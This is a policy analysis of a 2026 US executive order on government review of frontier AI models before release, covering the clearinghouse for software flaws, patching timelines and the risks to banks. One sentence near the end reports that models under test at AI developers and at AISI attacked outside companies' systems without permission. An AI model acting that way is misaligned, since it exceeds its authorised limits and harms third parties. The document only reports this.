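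The Treasury's lead role in the clearinghouse puzzled people in the industry. One source told Axios it was unclear what the department's "substantive expertise in this area" was, since CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology usually take the lead on serious vulnerabilities. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, similarly criticized the June order for giving the agencies with most of the government's technical knowledge only an advisory role in the clearinghouse. In *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them*, Frazier (2026) noted that Congress had created Cairncross's office in 2021 to coordinate cyber policy across agencies.

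There were practical reasons to turn to the Treasury. CISA was short of staff and had no Senate-confirmed director. One official told POLITICO that Cairncross's office had roughly three dozen people, down from nearly 100 under Biden. The Treasury secretary wanted the job, and the department had worked with financial firms for two years on AI, cybersecurity and fraud. In their letter, the trade associations called that work "a strong model of public-private collaboration". Mullin said that CISA would contribute its own tools.

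These are good reasons for the Treasury to lead a clearinghouse for banks, but they are less convincing for one that was also supposed to serve hospitals and utilities. A local water company has little to do with the Treasury, and Mullin's point about financial gain doesn't apply to an attacker who wants to cut off a town's water.

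## Why the signing was postponed and what changed by June 2

On May 20, 2026, the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to the Oval Office, where Trump was due to sign the order the next afternoon. It called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington, according to Frazier and Rozenshtein. The White House had already postponed the signing several times, according to Gold and Holmes in *White House postpones executive order on AI*. Trump signed an almost identical text on June 2.

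### Why Trump backed out

Trump told reporters that Thursday that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order, but did not say which. He said the order got in the way of America's lead over China, and added, "I really thought that could have been a blocker," according to Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order*.

Most accounts attribute the postponement to David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Cai, Haslett and Wendler (2026), in *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns*, reported that Sacks had helped review the order that week and that White House officials thought he supported it. He began to raise concerns on Wednesday night. On Thursday morning he phoned Trump "unbeknownst to anybody, his own staff included, and derailed it", a senior White House official said. Sacks did not respond to the reporters' request for comment.

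The evidence about xAI chief Elon Musk and Meta chief Mark Zuckerberg is weaker. Semafor reported that they and Sacks had persuaded the White House to drop the order, with help from sympathetic officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office. *Silicon override* (2026), a news report based on three unnamed sources, said the tech leaders had warned Trump that vetting could hold back a technology central to the US economy.

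Musk called the claim false. According to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*, he wrote on X that he still didn't know what was in the order and that Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign it. Meta also said that Zuckerberg had spoken to Trump only afterwards. Axios placed all three men's conversations with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. That timing is consistent with either version, because Trump could have decided early on Thursday and spoken to Musk and Zuckerberg later that morning.

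Four people told Cai and colleagues that the delay was also partly because several chief executives could not come at such short notice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had planned to send less senior people. The absences might explain why Trump postponed the ceremony, but not why officials then changed the text. He later signed the order in private, according to the lobbying firm BGR.

One of Axios' sources gave a simpler explanation, saying Trump "just hates regulation". The source called the order "just something doomers wanted", a dismissive word for people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe. But Trump accepted nearly the same order less than two weeks later, so his dislike of regulation can't be the whole explanation.

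Anthropic and OpenAI, the developers of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had both indicated that they favoured voluntary vetting, according to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026). Neither company was among those who reportedly stopped the order. Anthropic had less to lose than most developers because it was already keeping its best model off the market.

### The argument over voluntary review

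Sacks told Trump that AI companies were already cooperating with the government, and most of the major developers had indeed agreed to testing by CAISI. But Kahn noted that CAISI's experts don't necessarily have access to classified information or the hacking expertise of the intelligence agencies. The order would have brought in the NSA, which has both.

Sacks also argued that reviewing models before release would slow American companies and help China. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the order, conceded that participating would take a company time. But any company that feared losing its lead could decline, so the order could slow the whole industry only if companies felt unable to refuse.

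Sacks reportedly told Trump that voluntary vetting could work like a licensing system in practice, and that a later administration could make it compulsory. The draft barred officials from using it to create a licensing requirement, but informal pressure is harder to rule out. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) points out that the signed order doesn't say what happens to a company that stays out, which leaves agencies room to develop incentives. It also warns that voluntary standards may become conditions for government contracts.

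Formal licensing was less likely. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argued that a president can't lawfully require permits for AI models without authority from Congress, and that courts would quickly block any attempt.

Supporters thought dropping the order would make heavy-handed rules more likely. Frazier and Rozenshtein wrote that if a new model caused a wave of attacks and the government had no agreed procedure, the White House would have to improvise one under immense political pressure. They also thought large companies might hesitate to use the latest models if nobody could tell them how risky the models were.

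The treatment of Mythos Preview is the best argument on this side. The White House had opposed Anthropic's plan to give more organizations access to it, but had not applied the same scrutiny to OpenAI's programme for an almost equally capable model. Kahn called this "a kind of ad hoc licensing process" for a single model, and dropping the order would not end it.

### How the order came back

White House chief of staff Susie Wiles revived the order with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. Executives at several of the largest AI companies helped their case by telling officials that models were getting more powerful, so the White House could not put off an order forever.

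Officials worked through the weekend and met on Monday, June 1, with Sacks joining by phone. Trump decided that enough of the industry would accept a 30-day window and gave his approval that night. Aides wrote the final language on Tuesday morning, and Trump signed the order the same day. One person told WIRED that Bessent could now explore talks with China about a similar framework, a step that had been on hold until the administration settled its own policy.

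A source told Axios that Sacks had secured the shorter window, a voluntary framework and a limit to advanced models. Only the shorter window was new, because the May draft was already voluntary and limited to covered frontier models. Sacks may have blocked stricter proposals during the talks, but the texts don't show whether he did.

Sacks also wrote on X that participants had agreed to cover only models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", such as Mythos, and not routine updates such as the one from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026). The signed order doesn't include this limit, so a routine update that passed the classified test would count as a covered frontier model.

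### The two texts compared

The table compares the draft published by Gizmodo with the order published by the White House.

| Provision | May draft | June order |
|---|---|---|
| Government access before a model goes to other trusted partners | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Commerce Department's part in the consultation | Head of its standards institute | Commerce secretary, through the head of the institute |
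| Who sets the threshold for a covered frontier model | NSA director | Same |
| Who chooses trusted partners | Developer and government together | Same |
| Use of the review process to create mandatory licensing | Ruled out | Same |
| Easier access to security tools for community banks, rural hospitals and local utilities | Yes, including covered models "where appropriate" | Same |
| Clearinghouse for software flaws | Led by the Treasury, voluntary for companies | Same |
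| Prosecution of people who use AI to hack | A priority for the attorney general, under existing laws | Same |

The other differences are in abbreviations, capitalization and minor wording, plus a misnumbered paragraph that the June order corrects. Banks neither gained nor lost a provision in the twelve days between the two dates, but the shorter window could affect when they get a model.

The change at Commerce was small, because the head of the standards institute already worked for the secretary and the department still has only an advisory role. But naming a cabinet member may have given Commerce somewhat more weight after its fight with the intelligence agencies over testing.

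Some news reports made the change sound much bigger than it was. Axios wrote that the earlier version had "stricter requirements", and WIRED wrote that it "would have required companies to provide access", but the draft contained no such requirements. Just Security pointed out that many reports also repeated the error from May of treating the window as a wait before public release.

### First reactions

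Anthropic called the order "an important step in strengthening America's leadership in AI", and Sam Altman of OpenAI endorsed it in a short post on X. OpenAI published its own policy paper the same day, and one of its executives told POLITICO that the company planned to push for mandatory evaluations of advanced systems. Sacks had feared that the order would lead to such a requirement.

Lawyers mostly found that little had changed. In *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, Pompilio (2026) described the text as "nearly identical" to the leaked draft. Arnold & Porter thought the order made some concessions to Trump's concerns but kept its "core architecture", including classified review, intact.

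Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, counted the shorter window as a "minor win" for the industry. But he wrote that much of what companies had complained about remained, including the government's power to set the standard and its role in choosing who gets early access. In this view, Sacks got the signing delayed but "lost the war when practically the same document was signed anyway".

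In *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order Reveals Accelerationists Still Rule*, the think tank CSIS argued, to the contrary, that worries about Mythos had done very little to change the administration's approach. It also doubted that the order would change how developers dealt with the government. The "accelerationists" in the title are people who want AI developed as fast as possible with little regulation.

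The two readings have different starting points. Compared with the May draft, Sacks got one concession and lost on everything else he had objected to. But his side had already won before that draft leaked if the starting point is the drug-style approval that Kevin Hassett suggested on May 6. CSIS's reference to a "softening" of the draft's language is less well supported, because only the number of days was softened.

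*Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach*, from the free-market group CEI, welcomed the rejection of licensing but criticized what it saw as hints of a growing government role in identifying frontier models and selecting partners. Just Security, writing from a very different political position, had a related worry. Because the order sets no end date for the partners' early access, the government and a developer could restrict a model to a small group indefinitely, giving the developer's friends in that group an advantage over smaller competitors.

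That would require a developer to give up sales to the public, which most companies would be reluctant to do for long. But Anthropic had already kept Mythos Preview within such a circle for eight weeks when Trump signed the order.

Cybersecurity specialists asked who would do the work the order called for. In the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI*, Safa Shahwan Edwards wrote that community banks, rural hospitals and similar organizations often can't make full use of advanced tools, and that the order offered no matching investment in training. Sara Ann Brackett noted that the government's existing vulnerability database already had a historically high backlog, and expected that a Treasury clearinghouse would add to the confusion if it had no extra resources.

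Matthew Ferren of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote in *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, co-written with Nguyen, that finding vulnerabilities is often the easy part for defenders and that consistent patching remains unsolved. Ferren also suggested that the Treasury got its prominent role because it was one of the few departments with enough capacity left after cuts to the government's cybersecurity workforce.

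### What 30 days meant for patching

Anthropic said a serious flaw takes two weeks on average to patch, but that covers only the time until a fix exists. Users then have to install it, and by convention the finder waits about 45 days after the patch comes out before publishing details. The two periods total about two months. That would have fit within the 90 days in the May draft, with a month left to find and check the flaw, but it is almost twice the 30 days in the June order.

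Suppose government testers find a flaw in a payment program on day 7 and report it immediately, which neither text requires. If the repair takes the average two weeks, the patch comes out on day 21. Banks then have nine days to test and install it before the developer can give the model to other partners, compared with 69 days under the May draft. A bank might manage this on its office computers but would probably need longer for a payment system. If the testers found the flaw on day 20, the patch would come out on day 34, after the window had closed.

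The two-week average is probably also too optimistic, because it presumably leaves out the many reported flaws that had not yet been patched.

However, banks and software makers chosen as trusted partners could get the model two months earlier than under the May draft. If a developer gave them 60 days before the public release, the public would wait as long as under a 90-day government review, and organizations that can fix software would have the model for most of that time. If the developer gave them only one day, which neither text rules out, defenders would lose two months of preparation because of the cut.

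Raul Brens Jr. of the Atlantic Council questioned whether 30 days was enough for institutions that already struggle to move quickly, given that Washington had taken about two months to respond to Mythos. But a longer window protects people only if companies agree to it, and AI companies had asked for 14 days. The June order cut the window from 90 days to 30.

Sacks called the change a "game changer" because companies could now comply without delaying their releases. They can avoid a delay only if they can hand over a nearly finished model a month before its planned release to partners. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised developers to work out whether their release schedules should allow for the extra 30 days.

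## Early access and the banks after the order was signed

The order Trump signed on June 2, 2026, ruled out using its review process for mandatory licensing. On June 12, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Export controls normally restrict what a company can send abroad, but these forced Anthropic to withdraw the models from public use altogether. Adam Conner called the step unprecedented in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article for the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank.

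### Anthropic's shutdown and the staged release of GPT-5.6

The shutdown lasted 19 days, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), so it ended around July 1. De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, complained that the government had published neither its criteria for switching off a model nor a procedure for reinstating one. Banks, hospitals and universities that had built services on the models learned without warning that they could lose access. It is unclear whether the banks in Project Glasswing could still use Mythos Preview during the shutdown.

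On June 26, while Anthropic's models were still unavailable, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners and told the government who they were. OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it was starting with a limited preview "at the request of the US government". On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress cites that phrase as evidence of government approval.

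This differed slightly from the order's procedure, which lets the government have a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The classified test of which models qualify wasn't due until about August 1, so officials were probably relying on informal influence. De Mooy wrote that the process had run for eight weeks without published criteria, defined timelines or any legal basis beyond pressure on the companies.

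The partners had GPT-5.6 to themselves for about 12 days. If one of them had found and reported a serious flaw on the first day, a patch would have come out around July 10, assuming it took the two-week average that Anthropic reported in May. By then, the administration had cleared the public launch, and users would still have had to install the patch.

### The unpublished framework

The administration finished its model review framework in early August and decided not to publish it. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, companies can volunteer closed models, which users can access only through the developer, for government review under agreed security terms. The framework places no restrictions on open models after their release. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy called it "a pre-release cooperation mechanism" that was never meant for Chinese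 models such as Kimi K3.

When a Chinese developer releases an open model, American banks and criminals get access to it on the same day. The administration had considered other ways to limit Chinese models, including trade restrictions and an advisory against using them, but none of these would give banks early access or stop an attacker who had already downloaded a copy.

De Mooy accepted that the government could reasonably review powerful models before release, and that some of its methods should stay secret. But she pointed out that American export rules have long included public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, so that companies can tell whether the rules apply to them. The government could likewise name the hacking abilities that trigger a review of an AI model without revealing the tests.

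She also wanted a fixed end to each review, after which the developer could release the model unless the government invoked a specific legal power. The order's 30-day limit doesn't settle when a review ends, because outsiders can't tell when the 30 days start or what justifies an extension. This matters to banks, which could schedule extra staff to test and install patches if they knew when a new model would become public.

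De Mooy reported that, days after the signing, the administration told CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, to stop publishing its assessments of models. CAISI did publish at least one more, a joint assessment of Kimi K3 with Britain's AISI in July. If the report is right, banks would have less official information when deciding how quickly to prepare for a new American model.

The framework was still secret on October 13, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions*, on the legal site Lawfare, that it was unclear which models the framework covers and who has access to the document. It was also unclear whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction could affect AISI's testing. British and Japanese banks had already found in the spring that their access depended partly on Washington.

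### Whether voluntary review had become licensing

Writing for the Center for American Progress, Conner argued that the government was now setting secret standards for new models, influencing who got them early and deciding when the public could have them. He conceded that no single step amounted to licensing, but thought the steps together did. OpenAI had just seen Anthropic lose two products, so it had good reason to treat a government request as more than a suggestion. The timing supports him, since OpenAI agreed to the limited preview during Anthropic's shutdown.

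The administration's answer is in the order, which states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance, and the framework covers only models that companies choose to submit. This description of the law is mostly right. Even De Mooy, who strongly criticized the secrecy, wrote that the government lacked statutory authority to make companies hand over their models for review.

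However, the order's clause limits only what officials can do under that section, and the Commerce Department's export controls came from separate powers. A developer could therefore follow the order, or decline to take part as the order allows, and still have to withdraw its model.

Anthropic faced compulsion in June, though not under the order. OpenAI faced a request that it could legally refuse, but it might have faced a penalty for refusing. A person familiar with the talks described the same pressure in friendlier terms, telling Axios that the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". Conner's argument would be weaker if a leading developer had refused such a request and released its model without penalty, but neither he nor De Mooy described such an example over the summer.

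David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had reportedly warned in May that voluntary vetting could work like licensing in practice. Conner, from the other side of politics, reached much the same conclusion but wanted the government to keep its role. He accepted that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He wanted Congress to create a temporary power to restrict dangerous models, with public disclosure, court review and a way for Congress to overrule the president.

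His strongest objection was to leaving these choices to a president with a record of punishing opponents. He imagined the government secretly approving the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and refusing the Democratic National Committee. The government could also give one bank weeks to search its systems with a new model while a competitor waited, and the competitor would have no published criteria to cite in challenging the decision.

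### What banks and small institutions received

In early August, De Mooy said roughly 100 organizations had approved access. She didn't say how many were banks or which models they could use. There doesn't appear to be a public list of banks chosen as trusted partners under the order. Several large banks already had Mythos Preview or OpenAI's security models in the spring, so if a bank announced early access to a later model, outsiders might not be able to tell whether the order had made any difference.

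It is also hard to find evidence that the order's instruction to ease access to security tools got advanced models to community banks, rural hospitals or local utilities. There seems to be no public count of the institutions that have received such a model or any other new tool.

Banks did get access to a clearinghouse that offers information about software flaws and helps distribute patches. ABA Banking Journal's *White House announces cybersecurity clearinghouse for software patches* (2026) covered it for bankers in July, and AHA's *White House announces Gold Eagle initiative to improve cybersecurity for critical infrastructure* covered it for hospitals. The clearinghouse could help a bank with a small technology staff, but its staff still have to install the patches.

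CISA, the agency that was supposed to improve small institutions' access, issued a directive after the order. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that the directive encourages federal civilian agencies to fix the riskiest flaws first. It generally doesn't apply to private companies, though a bank could copy the approach. Nick Andersen, the agency's acting director, called for "ruthless prioritization" at a security conference in August.

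California announced a programme in August to help find vulnerabilities and respond to attacks on state systems and critical infrastructure. New York's financial regulator recommended that the firms it supervises review how quickly they find and fix flaws, but did not propose a programme to do the work for them.

Federal bank regulators continued to favour lighter demands on small banks. On September 29, Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, said that boards and managers should take an active part in preventing cyber incidents, but that oversight should depend on a bank's size and complexity (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman*). Scaling oversight to size and complexity is sensible for paperwork, but it helps less against a flaw in common software, because a large bank's size doesn't make the flaw easier to exploit or patch.

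*Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* (Bracken, 2026) reports that in November the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, published a framework for banks' use of AI. Participants at the Treasury's May roundtable had complained that they didn't know how regulators would treat AI tools used for defence, so guidance of this kind at least addressed a problem the industry had raised.

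### Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse

The White House announced the clearinghouse on July 14 under the name Gold Eagle, about two weeks after the order's deadline for setting it up. The White House (2026) wrote in its launch statement that Gold Eagle had already begun to take in and prioritize vulnerabilities, but gave no figures. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that the administration had not named the companies involved, chosen an agency to run daily operations or explained how it would protect the data.

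Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whose department leads Gold Eagle, said in the statement that the Treasury was working with companies to "safeguard our financial institutions". But the clearinghouse serves all critical infrastructure, and Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House launches Gold Eagle AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (2026) notes that the announcement was not aimed specifically at the financial industry.

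Reports of flaws come in through VINCE, an existing platform at Carnegie Mellon University. Software analyses and ranks them, then passes them to the university's CERT Coordination Center, which can contact the makers of the affected programs. CISA describes Gold Eagle as a way to check large numbers of AI-generated reports and remove duplicates. People who find a flaw by traditional methods should keep using VINCE.

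In Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), published a month after the launch, Katie Moussouris of Luta Security warned that the centre lacked the money for enough analysts and that reports could wait weeks or months for review. If Anthropic sent Gold Eagle a large part of its backlog of suspected flaws, they would just wait at Carnegie Mellon instead.

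Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security company Chainguard, thought the concern about false reports was "probably a bit outdated" because organizations had become better at telling real flaws from nonsense. But the maintainers of curl found no vulnerability in more than half of the reports they published from Anthropic's scanning service. Large companies with their own security teams may well have solved this problem before volunteer projects did.

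Lorenc and Moussouris saw more promise in other parts of the plan. Lorenc thought the government had an important role in telling people about vulnerabilities and how to respond to them. Officials know more than most companies about which industries criminals and foreign governments are attacking, so they could help a small bank decide which patches to install first. They could also suggest other ways to reduce the danger when an operator can't patch its equipment.

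Alex Stamos, the security chief at the AI coding security firm Corridor, saw no need for a government clearinghouse. He argued that the private sector was doing well and that the government should rebuild CISA, which already had the job of warning infrastructure operators. Several industry projects now do similar work, including Lightwell, run by IBM and Red Hat, the Linux Foundation's Akrites, and Athena, run by Lorenc's company, Chainguard. Lorenc therefore has an interest in how the government divides the work, but he said he hoped the projects and Gold Eagle would cooperate.

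Banks also have reasons not to report the vulnerabilities they find. A cybersecurity lawyer warned that giving them to Gold Eagle could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits, according to *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026). A 2015 law protects companies that share information about cyber threats, but it was due to expire on September 30 unless Congress renewed it. Wiley Rein advised companies that were unsure whether the law covered Gold Eagle to look for other protections, such as contract terms.

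A large collection of unpatched flaws would also attract hackers. Moussouris compared it to a "bug jackpot", since breaking into one database could be easier than breaking into a thousand software projects. In late November, the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network took some systems offline after an intruder got into part of them. The breach involved a different system and doesn't show that Gold Eagle's data were unsafe. But GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* had already identified companies' trust as the main condition for success, and a breach at the department leading the project probably reduced that trust.

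Gold Eagle does not seem to have published results by early December, so it is impossible to say how many patches it has sped up or whether it has led any community bank to install one sooner. In August, Moussouris had urged officials to record a baseline so they could measure progress later.

### Attacks on AI-found flaws

At the end of August, Andrew Bailey, who chairs the Financial Stability Board, told G20 ministers that cyber risk from frontier AI was the "most immediate concern" for the global financial system. Martin (2026) reported the next day, in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'*, that companies such as Microsoft were issuing more patches, but nobody had yet observed widespread attacks on the newly disclosed flaws.

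Seven weeks later, on October 21, the maintainers of the programming language PHP released patches for two flaws that could let an attacker take control of a web server. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had played a key role in finding the problem, according to *AI helped discover the PHP vulnerability* (Forlini, 2026). Roughly 70 percent of websites whose server-side language is known use PHP.

Scribner (2026) reported in *Black October* that the flaws had gone unnoticed for more than a decade. The security firm Wiz thought this was because exploiting them required complex technical work, which AI helped researchers do. OpenAI said that, to its knowledge, AI had found the flaws before attackers did. Defenders had hoped models like Mythos Preview would do this.

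But details leaked online and attempted exploits surged (Booth, 2026, *The AI-Discovered Bug That Could Have Become a Cybersecurity Disaster*). The NSA told organizations to patch immediately or go offline, and attackers were exploiting the flaws within days (Goldstein, 2026, *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*). Governments and companies briefly took dozens of websites offline while they installed the patches.

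A day after the patches came out, Scribner wrote that many organizations had so far avoided massive real-world harm, but it was too soon to judge the final damage. The episode still confirms two of the spring's fears, that an AI model can find a severe flaw in software used across much of the economy and that attackers can exploit it before everyone has patched. It also suggests that finding the flaw first helps defenders a great deal, because they had a patch to install when the attacks began.

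Scribner's account of the response describes the work of OpenAI and security companies but doesn't mention Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse the order created for this kind of emergency. Gold Eagle may have helped without publicity, but a public account of its part would have been an easy way to win the trust it needs.

AI was also helping attackers directly. According to The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit N-able MailAssure Flaw While AI Agents Exploit MONAI Label Zero-Day* (2026), AI agents used a zero-day in MONAI Label, a program for labelling medical images, to gain the highest level of control over a system. CISA added the flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities. Such attacks do not necessarily involve criminals. Earlier in the year, models being tested at several AI developers and at AISI had targeted outside companies' systems without permission.

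Google's researchers reported in November that hackers were using language models and agents to reverse-engineer security patches and exploit the flaws they found, according to *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026). The ECB's Frank Elderson had warned banks about this in May. A bank that delays installing a patch now has to assume that an attacker may be using a model to study it.

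There is less evidence about the banks. Scribner mentions that banks were detecting unauthorized AI agents inside customers' accounts and hurrying to contain the problem. An agent with a customer's password can get into an account without exploiting a software flaw, so the reports don't show that attackers had used vulnerabilities found by AI. Bracken describes the November breach at the Treasury's financial crimes bureau but gives no cause.

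None of these accounts describes an attacker using an AI-found flaw to stop a bank's payments, the first step in the IMF's chain of events, though such attacks could have happened without being made public. The more general spring warning about shared software proved right, but the warnings about the financial system remain largely untested.

### More patches and the November outages

The number of fixes kept growing. Microsoft fixed nearly 1,100 vulnerabilities in November, and Apple fixed more than 300 in a single release in October, according to Goldstein. Software makers combine many fixes in one update, so a bank doesn't install them one at a time. But each update changes more code, and the bank has to check that the changes don't break any system it depends on.

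Goldstein, a former Pentagon official who has also run technology for the city of Chicago and a hedge fund, used to let patches "bake in". Goldstein's teams waited while other organizations installed them first, so they could learn of any problems before installing the patches themselves. Attackers now move too quickly for that wait to be safe when a flaw is serious. But installing patches sooner, with less testing, makes an accidental failure more likely.

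A series of outages in November drew attention to this danger. Grantham-Philips and colleagues, writing for the Associated Press, collected the organizations' explanations.

| Date in November 2026 | Organization affected | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | Microsoft | A hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer |
| 13 | Federal Aviation Administration | A malfunction in its network |
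| 16 | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug that affected internal hardware systems |
| 17 | Apple | An internal update |
| 17 | NSA | Scheduled maintenance, according to the agency; patching after the PHP alert, according to the director of national intelligence |

The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or caused by attackers. The companies also said they had no evidence of a cyberattack, and Microsoft added that AI agents had not caused its problem. The NSA's failure is the only one in the table that a named official attributed to flaws found by AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that patching after the PHP alert had kept some systems from coming back up as expected.

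The rush to patch therefore can't be blamed for the whole series of outages. Grantham-Philips and colleagues do report that work on the PHP flaws caused other limited outages and delays, so the NSA's trouble wasn't unique. But Goldstein notes more broadly that ordinary work on live systems took down email, banking and air travel before any enemy was involved. An organization that can't make routine changes safely will have even more trouble with urgent ones.

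JPMorgan's case matters most for the banking argument. The bug delayed transactions for the bank's customers and for other people sending money to related accounts, and it unsettled the financial system until the bank fixed it. The problem spread beyond the bank, as the IMF had described in the spring, but it did not lead to the cash shortages and forced sales that the IMF feared.

Recovery from an attack could be much harder. In the August letter, Bailey stressed that financial firms should be able to rebuild critical systems and data on empty machines. Martin compares this with the worst case in Britain's national risk register, in which attackers overwrite the hard drives of financial infrastructure. Restoring the systems could take years, and customers who no longer trusted their account balances might withdraw their money.

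On November 17, the day after JPMorgan's problem, American cyber authorities urged organizations to install an update for Java, a programming language that many big companies rely on. Any bank still checking its systems for PHP had to start checking for Java as well. The security start-up Calif, one of the first recipients of OpenAI's free credits in the spring, had used AI to help find the Java flaw.

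On December 1, officials from four financial regulators assured a House committee that they were watching the threat, Bracken reported. Bowman said the Fed was working "very closely" with the industry to understand how it used AI to find and patch flaws. Maxine Waters, the committee's top Democrat, questioned how seriously the administration took the danger and promised changes in January. Neither side gave a figure for how quickly banks were patching.

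### What a head start was worth

In April, a bank in Project Glasswing could use a model that the public couldn't. By June 12, less than ten weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic had opened Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards, to everyone. Export controls then forced it to withdraw public access. GPT-5.6 followed in July. Trusted partners may still get a new model earlier or with fewer refusals, but banks outside the group can now use this kind of model too.

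The PHP flaws show how little a short head start can achieve. OpenAI's partners got GPT-5.6 on June 26, and the patches came out 117 days later. Even if the partners had kept exclusive access for the full 90 days that the May draft allowed for government review, the public would have had the model before the patches came out. Finding flaws with a strong model takes time because someone has to run it on the right software, pay for enough attempts and check what it finds.

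Early access is most useful for flaws that the first users can quickly find and fix themselves. That favours software makers and banks with large engineering teams. For a community bank, installing the PHP patch on its web server in October was probably more useful than having GPT-5.6 in June.

Safeguards on public models delay attackers somewhat, but open-weight models will eventually remove that obstacle. AISI found in July that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models. If that gap holds, an open equivalent of GPT-5.6 would arrive between late October 2026 and late January 2027.
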